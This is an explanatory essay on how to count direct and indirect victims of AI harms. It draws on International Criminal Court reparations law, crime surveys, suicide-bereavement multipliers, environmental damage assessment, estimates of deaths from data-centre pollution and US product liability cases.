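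The declaration also covers victims whose offender is never identified or convicted. That would include many victims of deepfakes, whose makers are often anonymous. But it includes the victim's family only "where appropriate", and leaves each country to decide when that is.

In *Definition of a Victim*, the Victims Rights Working Group proposed using the 1985 wording at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The court's final rule is shorter and does not mention families.

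### Rule 85 and the Lubanga case

Rule 85 of the International Criminal Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence defines victims in two parts. The first covers any person who has suffered harm as a result of a crime the court can try. The second covers organisations, such as schools, but only if they suffered direct harm to property used for purposes such as education, religion or humanitarian work. The rule does not require individuals, such as a mother, to show that their harm was direct.

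In its first trial, the International Criminal Court (ICC) had to decide when relatives count as victims. In March 2012 it convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight in 2002 and 2003. During the case, the appeal judges ruled that a victim's harm must be personal but need not be direct. *ICC Appeals Court Allows Reparations for Indirect Victims* (2008) reported that they gave the example of a child soldier's parents, whose close relationship with the child makes their own suffering clear. The judges also ruled that only victims of the crimes charged could take part in the trial, and that applicants had to show their connection to those crimes.

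*Reflections on Victims Participation in the Lubanga Judgment* (Matete, 2013) reports that 129 victims took part in the case. Most were former child soldiers, some were parents or other relatives, and one was a school.

In April 2009, the judges in the Lubanga trial decided that an indirect victim's harm had to follow from the harm done to the child soldier. This excluded people whom the child soldiers had attacked. A villager whose house they burned, for example, did not qualify, despite having certainly suffered personally and though the house might have been spared if Lubanga had recruited nobody. Spiga (2010), in *Indirect victims' participation in the Lubanga trial*, argues that the court should have included these people wherever the children's conduct was causally linked to the charges.

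The line became harder to defend when the court decided on reparations, the remedies a convicted person owes to victims. The International Criminal Court's *Order for Reparations* (2015) accepts that families and communities can be indirect victims if they suffered from the aggressiveness of former child soldiers who came home. A mother may therefore qualify if her traumatised son hits her after the war, although a stranger he shot during the war does not.

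Thirty of the 129 participants described sexual violence that they had suffered or witnessed, but the prosecutor had not charged Lubanga with it, so people harmed only by sexual violence also did not count as victims in the case.

An indirect victim can also lose that status. The judges removed a father from the case after hearing evidence that his son had never been a child soldier. They also removed some participants whose testimony they found unreliable. Matete objects to these later removals, as did one of the judges, because the accounts of victims who did not testify were not tested as strictly. The same unequal scrutiny could occur in AI records, where the families who sue or speak to reporters are the ones whose accounts a company's lawyers will examine.

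### Reparations for people nobody can list

The 2015 order divides indirect victims into four classes: relatives, people who tried to prevent the crime, people hurt while helping a direct victim, and anyone else who suffered personal harm as a result of the crime. It recognises that "family" means different things in different cultures. Applicants must pass the but-for test and show that the crime was the *proximate cause* of their harm, meaning that the connection is close enough to hold someone legally responsible. They must prove their claim on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. Someone without identity papers can rely on a statement signed by two credible witnesses.

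Even with these concessions, many victims of a war will never apply. The court therefore ordered collective reparations, to be delivered by a separate body, the Trust Fund for Victims, through services such as medical care, counselling, housing and training. These programmes can begin before every beneficiary has been listed. The order can apply to whole communities, but their members are entitled to an award only if their own harm meets the test. The Trust Fund can consider including neighbours who don't meet it in its general assistance programmes, which do not depend on Lubanga's liability. The court suggested the same route for victims of sexual violence.

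In December 2017, the court set Lubanga's liability at $10 million. It found 425 applicants eligible and assessed the harm to each at $8,000, or $3.4 million in total. It then added an estimated $6.6 million for victims whom nobody had yet identified. One appeal judge, in an opinion published by the International Criminal Court (2019), accepted the collective approach in this case as a way to give some justice to all potential victims.

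Judges still need to count victims when they make collective awards. In the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, the International Criminal Court sent a reparations order back to the trial judges and held that they must give an intelligible calculation or explanation of the amount, based on the available facts. It is hard to see how they could do that without at least a rough number of victims.

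### The dark figure

Courts deal only with the crimes that reach them. Criminologists call crime that is missing from official records the *dark figure*. Governments estimate it by asking a random sample of people what crimes they have experienced, including any they didn't report to the police. In the US survey, victims usually say they reported fewer than half of violent crimes. If police in a city recorded 400 assaults last year and victims there reported 40% of all assaults, the real number is closer to 1,000.

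Repeated crimes complicate these surveys. A woman whose partner hits her most weeks cannot describe each assault separately. Researchers call this *series victimisation*. The US survey accepts the victim's own estimate of how often it happened, up to ten times, and the survey for England and Wales for many years counted no more than five. Suppose nine people were each assaulted once and a tenth was assaulted 52 times. The total is 61 assaults with no limit, 19 with a limit of ten and 14 with a limit of five. A limit stops a few extreme answers from swinging the national total, but in this example it leaves out most of the assaults. The number of victims is ten in every case, so it helps to publish both the number of victims and the number of assaults. Editors of AI incident records face the same problem when a teenager's classmates keep making fake nude images of her.

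Crime surveys cannot include murder victims, so murder counts come from police and death records. Surveys also miss crimes with no individual victim to ask, such as tax evasion, and crimes whose victims don't know that anything happened. They don't normally count an assaulted man's wife as a second victim, however badly the attack affected her.

### The ideal victim

In his 1986 essay *The Ideal Victim*, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie described the person others most readily recognize as a victim, who is not necessarily the one most badly hurt. His example was an elderly woman on her way home in the middle of the day after caring for her sick sister. A big man hits her on the head, takes her bag and spends the money on drink or drugs. She is weak, she was doing something respectable, and nobody can blame her for being there. The offender is big and bad, and a stranger to her. Christie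 added that she must have enough influence to make her case known, but not so much that she threatens powerful interests.

In his contrasting case, an acquaintance hits and robs a young man in a bar. The young man's injuries might be worse, but people would think he should have been somewhere else or should have hit back.

Christie argued from examples and did not measure how often his argument held, but it fits AI cases fairly well. A pedestrian struck by a driverless car comes close to his ideal victim. A 45-year-old man who has gradually become dependent on a companion chatbot does not, because he chose to use it, kept going back, and had something like a relationship with it. If editors and journalists react as Christie expected, the man is less likely to appear in the records than a pedestrian with a broken leg, even if he is worse off.

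The theory doesn't explain every omission. The villagers attacked by Lubanga's child soldiers were about as blameless as victims can be, but the court excluded them because of how it read the charges.

### How many people does one death affect?

Instead of listing affected relatives and friends, researchers can estimate their number with a *multiplier*, the average number of other people affected by each death. In 1973 the psychologist Edwin Shneidman wrote that every suicide left about six "survivor-victims", and officials repeated the number for decades. Berman (2011) reports in *Estimating the Population of Survivors of Suicide* that Shneidman based it on a common-sense idea of how many close relatives might receive compensation for a death.

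Berman asked 145 bereaved people, most of them members of a suicidology association, how many others the death had directly affected. The median estimate was 5.13 members of the immediate family, so Shneidman's guess was reasonable for close relatives. Including wider family, friends, colleagues and classmates raised the estimates to about 45 to 50 people for respondents who had lost a sibling or friend, about 60 for a partner and more than 80 for a child. These estimates are uncertain because respondents were guessing about other people's feelings, and Berman suspects that those hit hardest may also give the highest estimates.

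*How Many People Are Exposed to Suicide?* (Cerel, Brown and colleagues, 2018) replaced guesswork with a telephone survey that asked people about themselves. Of the 1,736 adults surveyed, 812 had known someone who died by suicide. From the respondents' ages and the number of such deaths they reported, the researchers calculated that 135 people had known each person who died. They call these people "exposed", which implies nothing about how they felt. An earlier telephone survey had produced an estimate of 425, so even this simple definition can give very different results.

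Far fewer people are seriously affected, though estimates vary. The Centre for Suicide Prevention's *How many people are affected by one suicide?* gives a range of 15 to 30, citing the same research. Cerel (2018) estimates in *Dispelling Myths About Suicide and Its Impact* that about a third of the 135, or 45 people, might be affected enough to seek treatment.

Verdery, Smith-Greenaway and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the reach of COVID-19 kin loss with a bereavement multiplier*, wanted an estimate while the pandemic was still going on, so they instead used family networks simulated from US birth, marriage and death rates. They infected part of the simulated population at random, applied death rates for each age, and counted everyone who had lost at least one grandparent, parent, sibling, spouse or child. They estimated 8.91 bereaved relatives per death, with 95% of the simulations between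 7.89 and 9.87. The estimate barely changed when they varied the share of people infected.

About four of the nine had lost a grandparent. Without them the figure is close to Berman's five, although the two methods have almost nothing in common. The multiplier counts family ties and does not measure grief, so a grandson who hardly knew the dead man counts as much as his widow. It also reflects a disease that mostly killed older people. Verdery and colleagues warn that the results would vary far more if deaths were concentrated among the young, so 8.91 is not a suitable multiplier for teenagers who died after talking to chatbots.

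### Twenty deaths, five totals

Suppose investigators conclude that a chatbot contributed to 20 suicides in one year. The multipliers give these totals:

| Who counts | People per death | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Those who died | 1 | 20 |
| Bereaved, meaning immediate family (Berman) | 5.13 | 103 |
| Seriously affected (Centre for Suicide Prevention) | 15–30 | 300–600 |
| Directly affected, as estimated by bereaved people (Berman) | 45–80 | 900–1,600 |
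| Exposed (Cerel and colleagues) | 135 | 2,700 |

A newspaper could report any of the last four totals as the number of people "affected", and the highest is about 26 times the lowest. Even "bereaved" does not correspond to a single total in the table. *Suicide exposures and bereavement among American adults* (Feigelman, Cerel and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for anyone who found the death of someone they knew greatly or to some extent distressing. In its survey of 1,432 US adults, 51% had known someone who died by suicide, 35% were bereaved in this sense, and 18% were greatly distressed. The people they had lost were most often friends, while parents, children, siblings and spouses made up less than a tenth.

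Multiplying also counts connections rather than people, so someone who knew two of the dead is counted twice in the bottom row. This hardly matters with 20 deaths across a country, but it would matter a great deal in a national total built up over many years, because 28% of adults in the same survey had known two or more people who died by suicide. Verdery and colleagues avoid the problem by counting each bereaved person once.

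### Is family a good guide?

The ICC has moved away from relying on family ties. In a case against another Congolese militia leader, Germain Katanga, the International Criminal Court (2018) held that Rule 85 depends on whether harm exists, and that it does not matter whether the indirect victim was a close or distant relative. The Ntaganda appeals then raised the question of whether people could qualify if the direct victim had merely been of "significant importance" to them. The International Criminal Court (2022) described this as one of several novel and complex issues and did not overturn the wider test.

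Research on suicide gives some support for counting people other than relatives as indirect victims. In *Profiling Suicide Exposure Risk Factors for Psychological Distress*, Bhullar, Sanford and Maple (2021) surveyed 2,346 Australians who had known someone who died by suicide, and grouped them statistically by their answers about contact, closeness, impact and the time since the death. About 28% of the group with the most severe and lasting impact were not relatives, while about 12% of relatives fell into the group that reported the least impact. Another group had seen little of the person before the death but still reported a heavy impact. The respondents were volunteers, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere, but a rule that admitted only relatives would clearly miss some of the people worst affected and include others who were affected much less.

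Family ties are much easier to check than grief, so a sensible rule would presume harm for the closest relatives and require some evidence of it from everyone else.

### Does a wide definition dilute the worst cases?

Matete accepts that relatives and others may suffer immensely, but argues that a broad definition of indirect victims needs a way to limit their number. She cites a proposal by the legal scholar Stefanie Bock to make them prove both their relationship with the direct victim and the extent of their harm. The concern is partly that more victims would have to share the same money. If a court has $1 million for 100 former child soldiers, each can receive $10,000 worth of help, but admitting 400 relatives on equal terms would cut each person's share to $2,000.

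That calculation holds only if the relatives are included on equal terms. The 2015 order requires awards to be proportionate to the harm and allows the court to prioritise particularly vulnerable or urgent cases. A court can therefore recognise the 400 relatives and still put the children first. Excluding people can also do harm. The order warns that the narrow charges against Lubanga had mostly brought in victims from one ethnic group, which could cause resentment among the others.

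An incident record does not divide money among victims, so listing a widow takes nothing from her husband. But adding different kinds of victims together can still dilute the most serious harm. If an editor adds 20 deaths to 2,700 exposed acquaintances and publishes "2,720 victims", the dead make up less than 1% of the figure, and an incident that mildly upset 3,000 people would rank higher by total. Records can avoid this by giving each kind of victim a separate column and never adding the columns together.

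### What AI records can borrow

The court's four classes of indirect victim would fit easily into an incident database. Editors could add the missing tag for relatives and another for people hurt while helping. The requirement of personal harm would keep editors from tagging everyone who was upset by reading about an incident. Courts require more evidence than editors can usually gather, but an interview in which a mother describes her own breakdown would be enough for an entry marked "alleged".

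Editors could also combine a list with an estimate, as the court did for Lubanga. A record might give 425 identified victims, a separate range for the unidentified, and the method used to estimate that range.

The limits that criminal courts set on who counts as a victim are harder to apply to AI, because they come from the charges. Lubanga's judges could ask whether each applicant's harm came from the recruitment of children between September 2002 and August 2003 by a man they had convicted. Many AI harms have no such dates, and often no offender. An image generator may gradually lower illustrators' fees through the choices of thousands of clients, none of whom has broken the law. The 1985 declaration recognises victims even when the offender is unknown, but it still requires a crime or an abuse of power.

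If databases began to include secondary victims regularly, they would also need some version of proximate cause, because the but-for test alone doesn't limit how remote a harm can be. If a man dies after a chatbot gives him bad medical advice, his widow's depression passes the test, and so does the bankruptcy of the café where he had lunch every day. A court would reject the café's claim as too remote. An incident editor has no rule for excluding it and would have to rely on common sense.

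## How does environmental damage assessment put a number on harm spread over many people?

The judges in the Lubanga case had to estimate the harm to victims nobody had yet identified when they set the amount of reparations. US officials assessing an oil spill treat the damaged marsh or fishery as something the public owns and work out what it would take to give the public back what it lost, so they don't need a list of victims. Air pollution researchers can estimate how many people a pollutant killed without being able to name any of them. Both approaches need a *baseline*, a description of how things would have been without the harm.

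### Replacing what the public lost

Under US law, Native American tribes and certain government bodies, including the federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), act as trustees for natural resources and claim money from polluters on the public's behalf. According to NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), a claim covers the cost of returning the resource to its baseline, compensation for what the public goes without in the meantime (the *interim loss*), and the cost of the assessment. Trustees must spend what they recover on restoring or replacing resources, or on the assessment itself, so individuals are not paid for their losses.

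The baseline is the condition the resource would have been in without the spill, so trustees apply the but-for test to a place. If a marsh was already shrinking by 2% a year, the polluter doesn't owe the public for that part of the loss.

Trustees often measure the interim loss with *habitat equivalency analysis*, which counts the services a habitat provides, such as shelter for animals, cleaner water, fishing and protection from storms. One *service-acre-year* is the services a healthy acre provides in a year. If oil halves the services of 100 acres of marsh for four years and the marsh then recovers completely, the public loses 50 service-acre-years each year, or 200 in total.

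NOAA then discounts later losses by about 3% a year because it assumes people would rather have a resource now than wait for it. The first year's loss counts in full, and each later year's loss is divided by 1.03 once for every year after the first.

| Year | Service-acres lost | Divided by | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.03 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.0609 | 47.1 |
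| 4 | 50 | 1.0927 | 45.8 |
| Total | 200 | | 191.4 |

The trustees now look for a project that provides 191.4 discounted service-acre-years. If the polluter plants a new marsh that starts working in the fifth year and provides full services for 30 years, each new acre is worth 17.9 service-acre-years with the same discounting. Just under 11 acres would then make up for the loss, or about 21 if the new marsh is only half as productive per acre. The actual acreage would be higher because a new marsh takes time to mature, and NOAA's example allows ten years for this.

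Hampton and Zafonte explain in a paper for California's wildlife agency that the cost of the restoration project becomes the measure of damages. Trustees never have to decide what the lost services were worth in dollars, which is much of the method's appeal. Slides from NOAA's Office of Response and Restoration, *Scaling Compensatory Restoration*, trace the method to a wish to avoid the high cost of valuing those services. But the claim then depends on the price of planting a marsh, so it will be small if the marsh is cheap to recreate, even if people loved the original.

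The method also needs a single measure to represent all the services a habitat provides. In NOAA's example, experts use the density of grass shrimp, so a spill that halves the shrimp counts as halving the services. NOAA warns that such measures give little information about whether anyone downstream benefits. The change in services must be small enough that each unit keeps the same value, since a pound of salmon is worth more after a failed harvest than in a good year.

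NOAA tells trustees to consider who loses from the injury and who gains from the replacement. These may be different people. A new marsh 30 miles up the coast can fully compensate "the public" without helping the village beside the old one. Habitat equivalency analysis measures harm to a shared resource well, but it doesn't separately count the losses of the people who relied on it most.

### Asking people what a loss is worth

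Some people care about places they will never visit. A man in Ohio may be upset that oil has killed sea otters in Alaska, and economists say he has lost *non-use value*. They estimate this loss through *contingent valuation*, asking a sample of people what they would pay to prevent the damage and multiplying the average answer by the number of households.

The best-known example followed the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which released about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. For the state's legal case, the economist Richard Carson and colleagues interviewed 1,043 people around the United States in person. Interviewers described the damage and a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill for ten years. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost the household a certain one-off tax. The first price varied at random between $10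 and $120, which let the researchers estimate the price at which half of households would vote yes. This median was about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion across the country. A later analysis of the same answers used the mean and produced an estimate of $7.2 billion. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million in 1991, so no court ruled on the survey.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle and colleagues ran a similar survey with a large random sample of US adults. One group read about a smaller set of injuries and another about a larger set that included harm to animals such as dolphins. Households would pay at least $136 on average to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger one. The second figure gives a national total of $17.2 billion. By the time the study appeared in 2017, BP had agreed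 to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994, in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, that such answers do not measure value at all. Their main evidence was that the answers barely change with the size of the harm. In one survey they discussed, respondents said they would pay on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Diamond and Hausman concluded that respondents were expressing approval of a good cause rather than pricing the birds.

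Defenders of the method, such as the economist Michael Hanemann, replied that this was a poor survey. Interviewers approached shoppers in malls and told them that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so all three losses may have seemed small. Carson later reviewed surveys that tested whether people would offer to pay more to protect more, and found that most did. In 1993 a NOAA panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, concluded that careful surveys were reliable enough to be a starting point for courts. Defenders also argue that leaving non-use value out of a claim amounts to valuing it at zero, which is surely wrong.

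The Deepwater Horizon survey passed the test of scale, as its respondents offered about 13% more for the larger set of injuries. Nobody knows what the right increase would be, since the first dead dolphin may matter more to people than the hundredth. Small errors in the average answer also have large effects, because each extra dollar across roughly 112 million households adds $112 million to the total. Contingent valuation can therefore show that many people lost something, but its dollar totals are much less reliable. Tomasi's *Considering Environmental Justice in Natural Resource Damage Assessment* describes valuing non-use services as controversial and rare in these claims, and trustees usually use equivalency methods instead.

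### Counting cases nobody can name

Pollution rarely leaves a mark that tells a doctor which patients it harmed. Epidemiologists instead estimate the *population attributable fraction*, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

*p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of people exposed, and RR, the *relative risk*, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

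In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 10% would normally fall ill in a year. Pollution from a factory reaches 2,000 residents and raises their risk by half, so *p* is 0.2 and RR is 1.5. Among the 8,000 people the pollution doesn't reach, 800 fall ill. Among the 2,000 it does reach, 300 fall ill instead of 200. The town has 1,100 cases, of which 100, or about 9%, are due to the factory. The formula gives the same share, 0.1 divided by 1.1.

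No one can tell these 100 patients apart from the 200 exposed people who would have fallen ill anyway. On average, each of the 300 has a one-in-three chance of having been made ill by the factory. None of them could prove on the balance of probabilities that the factory made them ill, even though it did so to 100 of them. The fraction may understate the number harmed, because pollution can bring forward an illness that would otherwise have come later in the year.

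The formula gives an accurate result only if the relative risk is accurate. If the people living near the factory also smoke more, smoking accounts for part of their higher risk. If the factory raises their risk by 20% rather than 50%, it accounts for about 40 of the 1,100 cases. Researchers have to estimate the factory's effect from studies that compare similar people, using a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on who later fell ill.

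### Which effects an agency has to count

The calculation so far covers one factory, but a factory, a road and a power station may each add too little pollution to worry anyone and together make a neighbourhood unhealthy. US environmental review used to deal with this explicitly. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. For decades, government-wide rules required them to consider three kinds of effect. *Direct effects* occur at the same time and place as the project, and *indirect effects* occur later or farther away but are still foreseeable. *Cumulative effects* are the combined effects of the project and other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever runs them.

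The noise from a new motorway is a direct effect, and the traffic from housing later built around its junctions is an indirect effect. The combined exhaust from the motorway, an old factory and a planned warehouse is a cumulative effect. A child who gets asthma from the housing traffic is a direct victim of an indirect effect.

In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote these rules, withdrew them. NEPA itself still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But the government-wide instruction to add up the effects of separate projects is gone, and each agency now follows its own procedures.

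The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in the same year, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah that a federal board had approved in 2021. Opponents objected that the board should have looked harder at the oil drilling the railway would encourage at one end and the refining at the other, which the American Bar Association's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term* describes as the project's indirect effects. An appeal court agreed. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records, and held that the board did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place. According to Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, agencies also need not analyse projects outside their control, and courts must largely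 defer to an agency's environmental documents.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, thinks it "breaks little new ground", because earlier Supreme Court cases had already limited what courts could demand. Kranz and Perls say it narrows the required scope of reviews. Both can be right, because the principle may be old, but the appeal court had been asking for more, and an agency that leaves out distant effects is now much less likely to lose in court.

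Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) quotes the Court's concern that a modest railway would be "turned into a scapegoat for everything that ensues". A NEPA review requires an agency to describe an effect, such as a refinery's smoke, before deciding. It doesn't assign blame for the smoke or make the railway company pay for it, which would be unfair. The people downwind will appear in some other review only if the extra oil requires a new refinery. If existing refineries process the oil instead, there may be no new project to review.

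### Deaths from powering data centres

These methods suit data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and many other services. The power stations and generators that supply them emit nitrogen oxides, and coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide. In the air, these gases form fine particles (PM2.5) that cause heart attacks, strokes and lung disease hundreds of miles away. Death certificates don't list data centres as a cause, so researchers estimate the deaths with attributable fractions.

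*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assigns data centres a share of power-station emissions equal to their share of a region's electricity use, so data centres that use 4% of the power are assigned 4% of the emissions. It adds an estimate for backup diesel generators, assuming that they emit a tenth of what their permits allow. A model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then estimates how the pollution spreads across US counties and how many illnesses and deaths it causes. For 2023, the estimate is 433 deaths, with a range of 320 to 546, and a health cost of $6.7 billion. Power stations account for all but 32 of the deaths. If demand grows quickly, the estimate for 2028 is 1,262 deaths and $20.9 billion.

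Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, estimate that air pollution from generating power for data centres caused 650 deaths in 2023, 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone. They simulate the grid to find which generators ran more because of data centres, then simulate air chemistry. When demand rises in Virginia, the extra power often comes from older plants in the Ohio Valley, according to the MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers' long-distance damage to air quality*. Virginia and Texas have most of the demand, but their death rates are only about half those of most Midwestern states. Data centres accounted for 3.8% of US electricity generation but 5.3% of the deaths from it, according to Edwards (2026) in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*.

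The two studies use different baselines. Suppose clean plants that always run supply 90% of a grid's power, and a coal plant that starts up only when demand is high supplies the last 10%. If a data centre uses 10% of the power, Han and colleagues' method would assign it a tenth of the coal plant's pollution, in proportion to its electricity use. Chen and colleagues' method would assign it all of the pollution, because the coal plant would have stayed off without the data centre. This but-for test is the better guide to the effect of building a data centre. But if a steelworks on the same grid also uses 10% of the power, the test assigns it all of the pollution too, and adding the two results would count every death from the pollution twice. Han and colleagues' averaging is safer for comparing industries or dividing up a national total.

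The increase in any one person's risk is tiny. Chen and colleagues find that data centres typically add 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms of fine particles to a cubic metre of air. If a city of a million people, where 10,000 die in a normal year, had an increase of 0.05 micrograms, everyone would be exposed. The exposed share, *p*, would therefore be 1, and the attributable fraction would simplify to 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. Muller (2026) uses this form in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*. With the two risk coefficients that Han and colleagues use, RR is between 1.0003 and 1.0006, which means three to six extra deaths a year, too few to notice in the city's death records.

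Pollution is easier to observe when it comes from one large site, such as Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. It draws power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, next to the Tennessee border. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide there. They compared each hour in 2026 with the same hour and date in 2024 and 2025, and the air within 5 km of the turbines with the air over similar land 10 to 20 km away. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. They ran the same comparison at 655 other urban locations, and none had an increase as unusual. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and the extra pollution followed the wind. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to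 cause the increase.

About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Of these, 76% are Black and two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. Qiang and colleagues estimate 4.4 deaths a year, 82% of them outside Mississippi.

The death figures are model estimates based on satellite measurements of the pollution. Replacing one published estimate of how deadly fine particles are with a more recent one raises estimated deaths from 4.4 to 8.5. Neither figure includes harm from ozone or from particles emitted directly by the turbines, or childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide.

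The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution, health, economic risks from AI data centers* gives a similar figure for a Virginia data centre with its own turbines.

| Estimate | Covers | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | US data centres, 2023 | 433 |
| Chen and colleagues | US data centres, grid power only, 2023 | 650 |
| Han and colleagues | US data centres, 2028, fast growth | 1,262 |
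| Qiang and colleagues | Colossus 2's turbines, 2026 | 4.4 |
| Harvard School of Public Health | One Virginia site | 3.4–6.5 |

The Colossus 2 study also shows that leaving some victims out of an assessment can make preventing the harm appear not worth the cost. If regulators count the damage in every state, equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a new turbine's exhaust would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. If they count only the damage in Mississippi, or only the months a "temporary" turbine spends on one site, the equipment costs more than the damage it prevents.

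### How much of this is AI's doing?

Muller estimates that data centres caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. About $20 billion of it is from greenhouse gases, whose victims are mostly in other countries or not yet born. This part depends heavily on the price he puts on carbon, and the total falls to $9.9 billion if he uses about $50 a ton instead of $190. The remaining $4.6 billion is from local air pollution, which corresponds to roughly 460 deaths at his value of about $10 million per life. Most of what data centres do isn't AI, and Muller provisionally assumes that AI accounts for 15% of their energy use, which would make it responsible for about 70 of those deaths. AI's share has probably grown since, and it is close to 100% at sites such as Colossus 2.

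The blogger Andy Masley thinks readers easily mistake Han and colleagues' estimate for evidence of a large national problem. In *A crash course on US air pollution*, he puts US deaths from outdoor air pollution at about 83,000 a year. Chen and colleagues' 650 deaths are less than 1% of that. He warns that the dollar figures come from multiplying tiny risks by a large population and a standard value for a life, so they don't compare easily with ordinary costs. The people who die are mostly old, and he estimates that each loses three to four years of life, although he notes that another common method gives 10 to 14. For the 513 deaths from particles, that comes to about 1,800 years of life lost by his estimate and 5,000 to 7,000 by the other method.

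Han and colleagues agree with part of this. They call the national burden modest and say nobody should use their results to blame data centres for any particular person's illness. They also admit that their emissions data reflect regulations as of 2018. Masley accepts that data centres can do serious harm locally, and gives an earlier SpaceXAI site in Memphis as the clearest case. The two sides mainly disagree about whether tiny risks to millions of people deserve the same attention as larger risks to a few thousand.

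Numbers like these can also lose their definitions when others repeat them. Han and colleagues' model gave about 600,000 "asthma symptom cases" and 1,300 deaths for 2028. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* reported these as 600,000 asthma cases and 1,300 deaths "from the condition". Han and colleagues did not attribute the deaths to asthma, and one person can have many symptom cases in a year.

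### What would polluted information need?

Suppose fake news stories written by AI tell the residents of a town that some of their polling stations have closed. The town has 10,000 voters, and 20% of them see the stories. On election day, 6% of those who saw a story go to the wrong place, compared with 4% of everyone else. That is 120 people who saw a story and 320 who didn't, or 440 in total. The relative risk is 1.5, as in the factory example, and the attributable fraction is again 9%, so the stories sent about 40 of the 440 to the wrong place, though nobody could identify them.

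To do this calculation for a real town, a researcher would need data that are seldom available, including exposure and relative risk. Incident databases may record that a fake story existed but not how many people saw it, and the companies that know this rarely publish it. Ordinary surveys measure relative risk badly because people who see many fake stories may spend more time online and may have been more confused to begin with. An experiment that shows fake stories to randomly chosen people would avoid this problem, but researchers could not ethically use fake stories about real polling stations. They would have to use harmless topics and hope that the result carries over.

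The baseline is the hardest thing to establish, because people wrote fake news long before AI did. Suppose that without AI, human writers would have produced enough fakes to reach 15% of the town's voters. Then 430 people would have gone to the wrong place anyway, and AI would be responsible for misdirecting 10 people, not 40. Qiang and colleagues could compare Southaven with its own past and with 655 other places. But AI-written text has reached every town, so a researcher would have to compare places that received more or less of it, or use records from before chatbots arrived. Researchers who want a baseline for the next kind of AI system would have to start collecting data before its release.

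Loss of trust is even harder to measure because there are no clear cases to count. One could apply habitat equivalency by treating reliable information as a service. If residents' ability to tell true local news from false fell to 80% of its baseline for two years, the town would have lost the equivalent of 0.4 years of reliable information, before discounting. Whoever caused the loss might then owe the town a local newsroom for some period. But a news quiz score could be as rough a proxy as grass shrimp density. No public body acts as a trustee for information, so no one has the job of bringing the claim.

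Smaller shared resources would be easier to assess. The magazines that closed their submission portals because of machine-written stories have records of how many stories arrived each month before the surge, and they know when the portals closed and, in some cases, reopened. Without having to find any of the writers, an assessor could count the months in which they could not submit work and estimate the cost of hiring enough editors to open the portals for the same number of extra months.

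## What can people who never used a product recover when it harms them?

No public body can sue over a town's lost trust in its news, but a person injured by a machine can sue its maker under product liability law. That law deals with named people and proven losses, and for a long time only the buyer could sue. During the 20th century, US courts extended protection to other users and then to bystanders. They also limited claims, mostly those by relatives and by people who had lost only money, and those limits largely determine which victims of AI systems can recover anything.

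### From the buyer to the bystander

Under the old rule of *privity of contract*, people could sue over a faulty product only if they had a contract with the defendant. In Winterbottom v. Wright, an English case of 1842, a mail-coach driver who was lamed when his coach broke down sued the man who had agreed to maintain it. He lost because that agreement was with the Postmaster General. One judge warned that if the driver could sue, so could any passenger or passer-by injured when a coach overturned.

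New York's highest court broke with this rule in MacPherson v. Buick (1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but an inspection could have revealed the bad wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product will endanger life when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the purchaser will use it without further tests.

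MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), a man sued over injuries from a faulty power tool his wife had given him. The California Supreme Court adopted *strict liability*, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defect no matter how careful it was.

The same court extended strict liability to bystanders in Elmore v. American Motors (1969). The drive shaft of a nearly new station wagon had apparently come loose, and the car swerved into oncoming traffic and killed another driver. The court reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, while bystanders can't.

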